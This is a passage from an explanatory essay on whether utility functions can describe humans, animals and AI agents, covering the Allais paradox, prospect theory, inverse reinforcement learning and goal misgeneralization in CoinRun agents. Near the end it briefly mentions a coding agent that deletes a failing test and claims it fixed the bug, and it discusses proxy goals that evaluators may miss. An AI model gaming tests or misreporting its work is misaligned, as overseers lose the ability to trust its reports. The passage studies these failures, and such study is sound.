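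The post's example of a better model is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. Suppose option A pays 200 if an event happens and loses 200 if it doesn't, while option B loses 500 if the event happens and pays 500 if it doesn't. In a simplified version of the theory, the chooser imagines one outcome at a time and keeps a running total. Imagining the event happening adds 700 in favour of A, and imagining it not happening adds 700 in favour of B. The chooser picks an option once it is far enough ahead.

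If the event has a 60% chance, A has an expected utility of 40 and B has −100, so an expected-utility maximiser always takes A. Suppose instead that each of the chooser's thoughts has a 60% chance of being about the event. Someone who stops after a single thought takes A 60% of the time. Someone who waits until one option is two thoughts ahead takes A 69% of the time and needs about four thoughts on average. Waiting for a lead of three raises these figures to 77% and about eight thoughts. The model therefore explains hesitation and mistakes, and why people choose better when they take longer to decide.

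But the model still includes the payoffs of 200 and 500. Decision field theory keeps a scale of value and adds an account of attention. If attention never fluctuates, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility. According to the post, the payoffs don't change over time either, so van Gelder's complaint about fixed utilities applies here too.

### Holding a perception steady

Perceptual control theory, which William Powers introduced in the 1960s, treats an organism as something like a thermostat. The organism compares what it perceives, p, with an internal reference level, r, and acts to reduce the difference r − p. According to *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control*, we can predict the state such a system maintains rather than its actions, because many different actions can produce that state. To find out which perception an organism controls, researchers disturb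 a perception and see whether the organism counteracts the change.

Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems*, trained 14 honey bees to land on an orange dot holding a drop of sugar solution, then used a fan 20 cm away to blow air across the dot at 3.6 metres per second. Over nine windy trials, they moved the fan between the front, left and right. Thirteen of the bees landed every time, and the other never landed while the fan was on. The bees approached from various directions, tried again when the wind pushed them back, and came to favour flying straight into it. A fixed response to the sight of an orange dot would not have produced these adjustments.

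The bees are a good counterexample to the view that all insects are like the blue-shooting robot. They're less useful for deciding between perceptual control and utility, because a bee that maximised a liking for sugar would also fight the wind to get it. We can describe any system that holds p near r as maximising −(p − r)², which is highest when p = r. The two approaches differ more when goals compete. A utility function includes a rate of exchange, such as how much wind a bee will put up with for a richer syrup, while a single control loop has only a target. Jones and colleagues offered one food at one strength, so they didn't measure a rate of exchange.

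### The Allais choices

These criticisms are about what utility models leave out. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices in which the model makes a definite prediction about people, and the prediction often fails. In dollars, the options work like this, with one of 100 tickets drawn at random:

| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
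| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is a guaranteed million. Offered C or D, many of the same people take D, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. If someone who prefers A to B maximises expected utility, then

u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m) + 0.01u($0)

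Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0)

and subtracting 0.89u($0) gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m)

This is the reverse of the inequality for A and B, so no utility function fits both choices, however cautious or greedy the person is. In the table, A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so under the independence axiom those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

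Allais also proposed pairs of choices in which the second scales down the probabilities in the first. In the best-known version, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses the same prize both times. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants took the certain $3,000, but 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have switched from the $3,000 option to the $4,000 option.

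How often people violate the axiom depends heavily on how researchers ask. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 83 experiments on the million-dollar type of problem. In one by Kahneman and Tversky, 59% of 75 people made the Allais choices and nobody made the opposite error. In a later laboratory experiment with small payoffs, only 5% to 8% of people violated expected utility in either direction. The paradox was most common with large hypothetical prizes and when the middle prize was close to the top one. It was less common when researchers presented each option as a lottery in stages, and it tended to reverse when the risky option split its extra probability equally between the best and worst prizes.

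### Could the violations be mistakes?

People don't always give the same answer when researchers repeat a question, and this random error alone can produce the effect seen when probabilities are scaled down. Suppose someone maximises expected utility but makes errors of a fixed typical size. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, so errors reverse her choice more often. If the errors follow a bell curve and she takes the certain $3,000 80% of the time, she will take the 25% chance of $3,000 only about 58% of the time, which would look like a change of preference.

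*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people for the amounts that would make them indifferent. It found no systematic preference of the Allais kind. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that indifference amounts can also mislead when people make errors, and recommend checking whether the majority choice changes. In the example, errors reduce the majority from 80% to 58% but can't push it below 50%. By this stricter test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, 10% show the effect and 10% show its reverse.

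The gap probably reflects which prizes and probabilities the researchers picked. Echenique and Tserenjigmid gave an artificial chooser that doesn't maximise expected utility 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. It switched in the Allais direction in only 383 of them. In the rest, one option was usually so much better that the chooser picked it both times. So expected utility can approximate most choices well even for someone who predictably violates it in a small region. The earlier experiments concentrated on that region, so they are good evidence that violations exist but a poor guide to how common they are.

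### Framing and decoys

People's choices can change when only the description of the options changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described it as letting 400 people die, only 22% preferred it to a one-third chance that nobody would die. The numbers of survivors are the same in both versions, so a utility function that depends only on the number of survivors can't produce both majorities.

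People violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) when offered a decoy, much as slime moulds do when offered a third food. The psychologist Dan Ariely offered students subscriptions to *The Economist*. When the options were web access for $59 and print plus web for $125, 68% chose web access and 32% chose print plus web. Ariely then added print alone for $125. Nobody chose it, since print plus web cost the same, but the share choosing print plus web rose to 84%.

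Framing and decoys affect capuchin monkeys as well as people, according to experiments cited in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi, 2025). Not all such effects, therefore, depend on language.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation, prospect theory, changes the expected-utility formula in two places. For a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the value is

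V = w(p) × v(x)

The function v gives value to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and not to final wealth. It flattens out as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. The function w replaces each probability with a decision weight. A common form is

w(p) = p^σ / (p^σ + (1 − p)^σ)^(1/σ)

With σ below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

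Echenique and Tserenjigmid use v(x) = x^0.8 and σ = 0.7 in one of their simulations. These settings also produce Kahneman and Tversky's result with $3,000 and $4,000. If the value of $3,000 is set to 1, the value of $4,000 is 1.259.

| Option | Decision weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.676 | 0.851 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.256 | 0.322 |

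The chooser takes a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The weight given to a prize falls by about a third when its probability drops from certainty to 80%, but by only about an eighth when it drops from 25% to 20%.

The value function accounts for the disease problem even without distorted probabilities. When people think in terms of lives saved, a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 0.80 times as much as saving 200 for certain. When they think in terms of deaths, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is 0.92 times as bad as 400 certain deaths. So they choose the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

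Prospect theory still assigns every option a single value, and the chooser takes the option with the highest. It departs from expected utility because the weights it applies to outcomes aren't probabilities. The Allais paradox therefore doesn't prove that no scale of value can describe human choice.

The framing results are a bigger problem. Kahneman and Tversky assume that people edit the options before valuing them, for example by deciding what counts as a gain. The theory has no general rule for predicting which reference point someone will adopt. The wording of the disease problem makes the reference point obvious, but someone who gets a smaller raise than expected could treat it as a gain over last year's salary or a loss compared with the expected one, and v doesn't determine which. The stimulus objection therefore also applies to prospect theory, at the editing stage.

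The theory's formula also doesn't cover all choices between lotteries. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. It found both of Allais's effects near the classic numbers. Over much of the rest of the range, the pattern in the million-dollar problem reversed, and people preferred blends of a sure payment and a gamble to either alone. The leading alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory in its usual form, don't predict this combination. The most common individual pattern accounted for only 15% of observations, so one formula with one set of numbers is unlikely to describe everyone.

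### People and monkeys on a budget

People do much better in tests of the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which the worms passed on seven easy budget lines. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budget lines each. On each line, the participant divided money between two accounts, and the computer paid out one of them, chosen with equal probability. The line set how much money the participant had to give up in one account to put more in the other. The average score on Afriat's index was 0.881, which means the budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions.

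This is much better evidence than the worm result, because each person made all 25 choices and the lines cross so often that a random chooser almost never passes. People whose score was one standard deviation higher also had 15% to 19% more household wealth. But GARP doesn't test whether the preferences make sense. Someone who always put everything into the left-hand account would score a perfect 1, even though both accounts are equally likely to pay out, so this is clearly a mistake when the right-hand account pays more.

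In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) offered rhesus monkeys bundles of two drinks and measured how much of one drink the monkeys would give up for more of the other. The preferences were transitive and stayed consistent when the number of options changed, and the researchers could predict choices they hadn't used to fit the model. Choices varied from trial to trial, so this consistency applies to what each monkey chose most often.

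In an earlier experiment, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) gave capuchins tokens to spend on two foods. They then halved the price of one food and reduced the number of tokens so that a monkey could still just afford what it had bought before. The capuchins bought more of the cheaper food, as GARP requires. This is weak evidence on its own, because a monkey that spent its tokens at random would also buy more of the cheaper food on average. For example, if it had 12 tokens and each food cost one token, it would buy an average of six pieces of each. If it then had 9 tokens and one food was half price, it would buy an average of nine pieces of that food.

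The same reasoning weakens a popular defence of utility models, that microeconomics predicts human behaviour well from a very simple model of rationality. A commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* makes this argument, citing the predictions that people buy less when prices rise and that rent ceilings cause shortages. These predictions are useful, but shoppers who spent their budgets at random would also buy less of whatever became more expensive. The monkeys' choices between new bundles of drinks are better evidence for utility models, because a random chooser wouldn't match them.

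A modeller can easily go wrong even in a simple task, as choices between mixed foods show. D'Onofrio and colleagues let 12 capuchins choose between a piece of a favourite food and the same piece plus a bit of a food they liked much less. The monkeys ate the less-liked food on its own, and as a group they preferred two bits of it to one. But eight of the 12 showed no preference for the combination when the next trial followed after 10 seconds, compared with only five when it followed after 30 seconds.

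These choices are consistent with a ranking of the options, since an animal may be indifferent between one piece and two. But they rule out a model that adds up a fixed value for each food. The effect of timing suggests that eating the extra piece can delay the next piece of the favourite food, so the extra piece's value may depend partly on the pace of the experiment. An experimenter who recorded only which foods were on the tray would miss this.

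### A common scale in the brain

Recordings from monkeys' brains give some evidence for a single scale. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006), monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, then a drop of A is worth three of B to it. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired in proportion to the value of the chosen juice measured this way, whichever juice it was and whichever side of the screen it appeared on. We would expect to find such a signal if the brain compares different goods on one scale.

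Ballesta and colleagues later stimulated the same region electrically while monkeys considered their options, which changed the juice they chose. This partly meets the demand for evidence from an intervention, which the recordings from the macaque amygdala did not provide.

In other recordings, these neurons adjusted to the range of values on offer, so a given amount of juice produced a smaller response when much larger amounts were available. Rescaling every option equally doesn't change which one is best, but an adjustment that affected some options more than others could reverse preferences, as happens with odours in worms.

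Before the juice experiments began, the monkeys had learned over many sessions what each symbol on the screen meant, and the options differed only in the kind and amount of juice. The neural activity is therefore good evidence that monkeys can put familiar goods on one scale, but much weaker evidence about how a monkey would value something it had never seen.

### How finely may we describe the options?

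A defender of expected utility can rescue the Allais choices by describing the outcomes in more detail. Ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than simply ending up with nothing, because it comes with regret. Call this outcome "$0 with regret". It replaces the plain $0 in option B only, so the two inequalities become

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0 with regret)

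0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m)

A utility function can fit both choices if it treats $0 with regret as a different outcome from $0 alone. For example, let u($0) = 0, u($1m) = 1 and u($5m) = 1.2. The choices then fit if u($0 with regret) is below −1, which means the regret is worse than gaining a million dollars is good.

Grant (2016) makes this defence more generally, arguing that classic experiments such as Allais's don't convincingly challenge the theory, because even a tiny doubt about what participants had in mind could overturn the conclusion. Stecher et al. (2020) propose that people dislike receiving nothing. Their experiments supported this, but gave little support to the idea that people are drawn to certainty. A simple dislike of $0 can't save expected utility, because lowering u($0) changes both of the original inequalities equally. People would have to dislike any option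 that carries a chance of nothing, however small.

The philosopher John Broome asked when we may count two outcomes as different. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But between home and the mountains, he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless we count staying at home after turning down the mountains as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

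Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice is then consistent if it's reasonable to care about cowardice; otherwise he's irrational, and we can't excuse him by relabelling the outcomes. By the same test, "200 saved" and "400 die" are the same outcome when 600 people are at risk, so the people who switched in the disease problem were inconsistent.

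This gives the axioms some content, but we can no longer tell from behaviour alone whether someone obeys them, because we first have to decide what it's reasonable to care about. That judgement is difficult for people, and it's hard to know what it would mean for a worm. A psychologist predicting answers to the disease problem also has to distinguish the two wordings, whatever the result of Broome's test, because people respond to them differently.

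Describing options more finely also reduces predictive power, as it did for the agent choosing among X, Y and Z, and the loss grows quickly with the number of options. A utility function over five snacks has five numbers, which cover all 26 possible menus of two or more. If the utility of a snack may depend on what else is on the menu, the function has 75 numbers, and if it may also depend on which of two wordings the menu uses, it has 150.

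As with the vanishing foods, a rule about how context matters can restore most of this power. If regret explains the Allais choices, that regret should depend on what people find out. Someone who takes D and gets nothing usually doesn't know whether C would have won. If the organisers promise to announce the ticket number, someone who takes D and loses on ticket 1 will learn that C would have paid $1 million, so more people should choose C.

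### Does the objection grow with capability?

The experiments don't show that utility models fit worse as minds get richer. People came close to passing a GARP test far stricter than the one worms passed, and a single extra odour can reverse a worm's preference. The models' success depends more on the task than on the species. In each successful case, the experimenter varied the amounts of a couple of familiar things, and the chooser had little doubt about what they were.

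On a fixed task, greater capability seems to make choices more consistent. Choi and colleagues found that people with more education and income chose more consistently, and Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a study in which members of the general public violated expected utility theory more often than students did.

But capable creatures can also interpret the same choice in more ways. Unlike a worm, a person can think of a job offer as a promotion or as a reason to leave home, and may rank it differently under each description. A language model's answer can similarly depend on the wording of its prompt. As the number of possible descriptions grows, a ranking measured under one description applies to a smaller share of the situations the person will face.

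More detail doesn't always make people's choices less consistent, though. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that decoys worked when researchers described products entirely in numbers, but usually failed when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. The Economist's bare list of subscription prices was an ideal setting for a decoy. A sparse description can lead people to make comparisons they wouldn't make with the product in front of them.

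To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the number of kinds of option offered to the same individuals, while holding constant the number of choices and the chance that random choices would pass the consistency test. They would then need to repeat the experiment in several species. If the stimulus objection is right, consistency should fall as new kinds of option are added, even when the animal knows each of them well. If the inconsistency comes mostly from unfamiliarity, consistency should recover with practice.

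## Can behaviour show which utility function an agent has?

Several utility functions may fit everything an agent has done so far but predict different choices in a new situation, so a good fit can still leave us unsure which function the agent has. The airline passenger's utility function was easy to infer because she faced known odds and we knew exactly where she became indifferent. Someone watching an animal or a robot usually has to infer its utility function from its behaviour alone.

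Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and an algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most reward. IRL starts from the policy and looks for the reward function. The utility of a whole history is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts 0.9 times as much.

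Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give AI systems reward functions that would make them behave well. They saw that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including a constant reward, which fits any policy. They therefore chose the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the constant reward, but the behaviour doesn't show that the agent's own reward has the widest margin.

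### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel and has a discount factor of 0.9. We now add 9 points for entering a park, and subtract 1 for each further step it spends there and 10 for leaving. If the robot leaves on its next step, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9, which cancels the 9 points for entering. If it stays forever, the discounted losses also add up to 9. The robot therefore has no reason to change its route, although someone who read the new reward function might think it had strong preferences about parks.

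This kind of change is called potential shaping. For any function Φ that gives each state a number, and a discount factor γ, the new reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 10 in the park and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole history the added terms cancel, except for the starting state's term, which the agent can't affect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that, under a standard model of a slightly random agent, behaviour identifies a reward only up to such changes, however much data we collect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous settings and shows that rewards for things the agent never does can also vary freely.

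Potential shaping is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same, because it never changes which policy is best. Other differences between utility functions may affect behaviour only when the environment changes. Suppose a customer presses the button on a drinks machine that gives tea or coffee with equal probability. She may value tea at 10 and coffee at 0, or the reverse. Either way a press is worth 5 on average, so if walking past is worth 3, she presses. If the owner then refills the machine so that 90% of the drinks are tea, a press is worth 9 to her if she prefers tea and 1 if she prefers coffee. Both utility functions fit her earlier choices, but she will now press only if she prefers tea.

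Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their result covers rewards that can depend on where an action leads. If some actions have different outcome probabilities in a new environment, we can find a reward function that fits the behaviour in the old environment perfectly and gives those actions any expected rewards we choose in the new one. So a reward inferred in one environment may give us no information about the value of those actions in another.

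### What mistakes reveal

The same work ranks types of data by how much they reveal about a reward. The behaviour of a perfect maximiser is among the least informative, because its choices between fruits, for example, reveal only the order in which it prefers them. Suppose instead that someone takes an apple over a banana 90% of the time and a banana over a cherry 60% of the time, with errors that follow the exponential formula used earlier for the mouse and the cheese. The gap in utility between two fruits is then proportional to the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the preferred one, which is 2.2 for apple over banana and 0.4 for banana over cherry. We can infer from her mistakes that the first gap is more than five times the second.

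So an agent that becomes more skilled at a fixed task may fit the utility model better while revealing less about its utility function. Skalse and colleagues caution that the extra information from errors depends on their exact form. Choices between lotteries, like the airline passenger's, can provide information about utilities without errors, but only if someone offers the agent those lotteries.

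Watching the same agent in different environments helps too. The customer's reaction to the refilled machine would show which drink she prefers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to results, the inferred reward will carry over to new environments even if we haven't identified it completely. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also doesn't require the exact reward, only one that leads a player to respond to an opponent as the true reward would. Even a reward like that can be impossible to find if we have seen the player face only one strategy.

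All of this assumes that we know what the agent believes. A man who carries an umbrella on a sunny day may expect rain, or may just like carrying umbrellas. *Math for AI safety* states that we can't recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two produce the same actions. If we already know the goal, though, competent behaviour across enough changes to the environment determines the agent's model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) tries only to find the range of actions that remain possible in a new setting, given our uncertainty about the agent's world model.

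### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises utility, perhaps with small errors. People also make systematic mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer if we don't know how rational an agent is. We observe only the agent's behaviour, or policy, which they split into a reward (what the agent wants) and a planner (whatever turns that reward into the policy, including any biases).

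In a simple example, Ben always has apples on his desk. He eats an apple when the biscuits are in the cupboard and a biscuit when they are on the desk. A natural explanation is that he prefers apples but gives in when he can see a biscuit. Each pair in the table produces exactly the same behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What would be best for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option, but gives in to any biscuit he can see | Apple 1, biscuit 0 | Hiding the biscuits |
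| Takes the best option | 1 for what he eats in each situation, 0 for the other snack | What he already does |
| Takes the worst option | −1 for what he eats in each situation, 0 for the other snack | Getting the other snack each time |
| Follows a fixed habit | 0 for everything | Nothing makes any difference |
| Takes the worst option, but gives in to any biscuit he can see | Apple −1, biscuit 0 | Getting a biscuit every time |

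More observations can refute a particular planner. If Ben ignored biscuits in a glass jar, we would have to drop the idea that he gives in to every biscuit he sees. But observations can never refute a reward, because for any reward and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Asking Ben what he wants doesn't solve this problem, since his answer is more behaviour, and we would have to assume that it reflects his reward.

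Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that fits contains enough information to work out the policy, because we can run the planner on the reward. So the simplest pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
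2. Given the policy, a few lines of code are enough to build "maximise a reward for doing this", "minimise the negative of that reward" or "do this out of habit, with no reward".
3. These three pairs are therefore always among the simplest that fit.
4. Any sensible pair also has a mirror image, with the reward and the planner both reversed, that costs only two extra minus signs.

The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation of a person is more complex than the three trivial ones. Their reasons are that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail and that people disagree about what is rational.

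A standard simplicity rule can also count against the mirror image. If reversing everything takes ten extra bits, the rule makes the mirror image about a thousand times less likely. But the number of extra bits depends on the language used for the descriptions, and the same rule would favour the reversed Ben in a language where planners minimise by default. The trivial pairs are harder to dismiss, because describing real human biases could easily take more code than the few lines these pairs need.

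All five pairs predict the same snacks, so someone who only wants an as-if model can use any of them. Which pair is correct matters to someone who wants to help Ben or to know what an AI system is aiming for. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a helper knows nothing about the true reward, then whatever policy it follows, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

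People often agree when they judge each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how others go wrong. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them.

### Small errors in the model of the agent

In practice, IRL researchers assume a planner, usually a perfect maximiser or one that makes random errors, though real people are neither. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how inaccurate this assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong. The assumption of a perfect maximiser must be exactly right. The standard model of random errors can still lead to the best policy when the real agent errs in some other way. This requires the agent to take the best action more often than any other in every situation, which Ben does not do when the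 biscuits are on the desk.

More surprisingly, a small error in the discount factor can also lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. Suppose an observer assumes that the delivery robot's discount factor is 0.91 when it is really 0.9. The observer will treat any park rewards that cancel out at 0.91 as harmless, such as 9,100 points for entering and −10,000 for leaving one step later. At 0.9, the loss on leaving counts as only 9,000, so each visit earns 100 points. A robot given this inferred reward would run in and out of the park and ignore its parcels.

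Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this can happen however small the error in the discount factor. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. With even a slightly wrong discount factor, nobody can guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5. The same holds for a slightly wrong model of how actions lead to results, but misjudging how random the agent is does no harm in the standard models. The sensitivity to the discount factor is a problem for anyone studying people, because estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

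These are worst cases, though. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would never infer a reward of 9,100 points for entering a park, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an earlier experimental study in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors, but better models led to smaller ones. Other researchers have built known human habits into their models, such as discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future. Attempts to learn the planner from data have run into serious practical difficulties.

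A good fit to the assumed planner doesn't guarantee the right reward either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own.

### Does a moth seek the light?

People have long explained moths circling a lamp in two ways. One is that the moth seeks light, perhaps because light marks a gap in the leaves. *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light* describes the behaviour as positive phototaxis, or movement towards light. The other is that the moth steers by keeping the moon at a fixed angle, which gives a straight course when the light is very far away but a spiral when it is a nearby lamp. We could write the first explanation as a utility for being close to light and the second as a utility for keeping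 a fixed angle to it. Both would account for a crowd of moths around a street lamp.

In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) recorded insects' flight in three dimensions in a Costa Rican forest and in the laboratory. They found that neither explanation was right. Near a lamp, the insects mostly flew at right angles to the light, with their backs tilted towards it. At night the sky is normally the brightest thing around, so an insect that keeps its back to the brightest region stays upright. Beside a lamp, the same reflex tips the insect sideways, and its lift pulls it round in a circle.

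The researchers then changed the light in ways that led the explanations to predict different behaviour. They switched between two lamps while insects were circling. An insect using the light as a compass should keep it on the same side, but in 25 of the 37 trials where an insect moved to the new lamp, it began circling in the opposite direction. When they lit a white sheet overhead, a light-seeking insect should have gathered at the light, but the insects flew along underneath the sheet. When they lit a sheet on the ground, insects flipped over and crashed. A simulated insect that only tilted its back towards the light reproduced the circling and the crashes.

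Intervention settled a question that more hours of watching street lamps might not have. It also showed the danger of considering too few candidate explanations. An IRL algorithm that could choose only between closeness and angle would have picked whichever fitted better, with no sign that both were wrong. Some doubts remain, because oleander hawkmoths and fruit flies flew over the lamps undisturbed, and Fabian and colleagues didn't test what draws insects in from far away.

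Different combinations of goals and beliefs can also produce the same behaviour. A moth that aims to keep its back to the brightest light will behave exactly like one that aims to stay upright and believes the brightest direction is up. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving the moth better information about gravity. If it then levelled out beside the lamp, staying upright would be the better description of its goal.

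### A coin at the end of the level

For most of the history of flying insects, the brightest direction was up. Training can create a similar coincidence for an AI agent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

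The training levels fit "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the wall" equally well, so nobody could have told them apart by watching the agent there. To separate the last two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and every time kept moving right, through the wall.

This test also showed that looking inside a system can mislead. The agent's network included a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides training but doesn't choose the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Someone who took these values for the agent's utility would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

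Inspecting an agent's internal state can still rule out some explanations of its behaviour. For instance, the agent might have wanted the coin but been bad at finding it in new places. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which counts against that explanation.

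Varying the environment works well here. Moving the coin in a test reveals what the agent has learned, but doing so during training changes what it learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level were enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

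In both cases, someone had to think of the right thing to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but either choice would have been consistent with its training, which never distinguished colour from shape. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents did well in test levels where the same behaviour achieved both the intended goal and a substitute. In levels where the two goals required different behaviour, agents that missed the intended goal still seemed able to pursue the substitute. An evaluator who hasn't thought of the substitute may test only the first kind of level and see nothing wrong.

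With animals, we can make a good guess about which goals to test for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so an observer can often work out what an animal believes from what it does. For language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and if a model only produces text, we have no separate actions to check its statements against. Models that act as agents provide more evidence. If a coding agent reports that it fixed a bug but instead deleted the test that exposed it, we can compare the report with what it did.

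## Must a capable agent come to obey the axioms?

People who forecast how advanced AI will behave can't infer its utility function from its choices, because it doesn't exist yet. Many of them argue instead that an agent that breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms will lose things it values, so a capable enough agent will end up obeying the axioms, whatever it wants. This is a coherence argument, where coherence means satisfying them.

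### From a theorem to a forecast

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the axioms and derived a utility function from them. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a forum post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT), traces the AI version of the argument to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro presented the expected utility theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". He used "vulnerability" to mean a flaw that makes a system lose resources for nothing in return. An AI that can rewrite itself would have a reason to find and remove such flaws.

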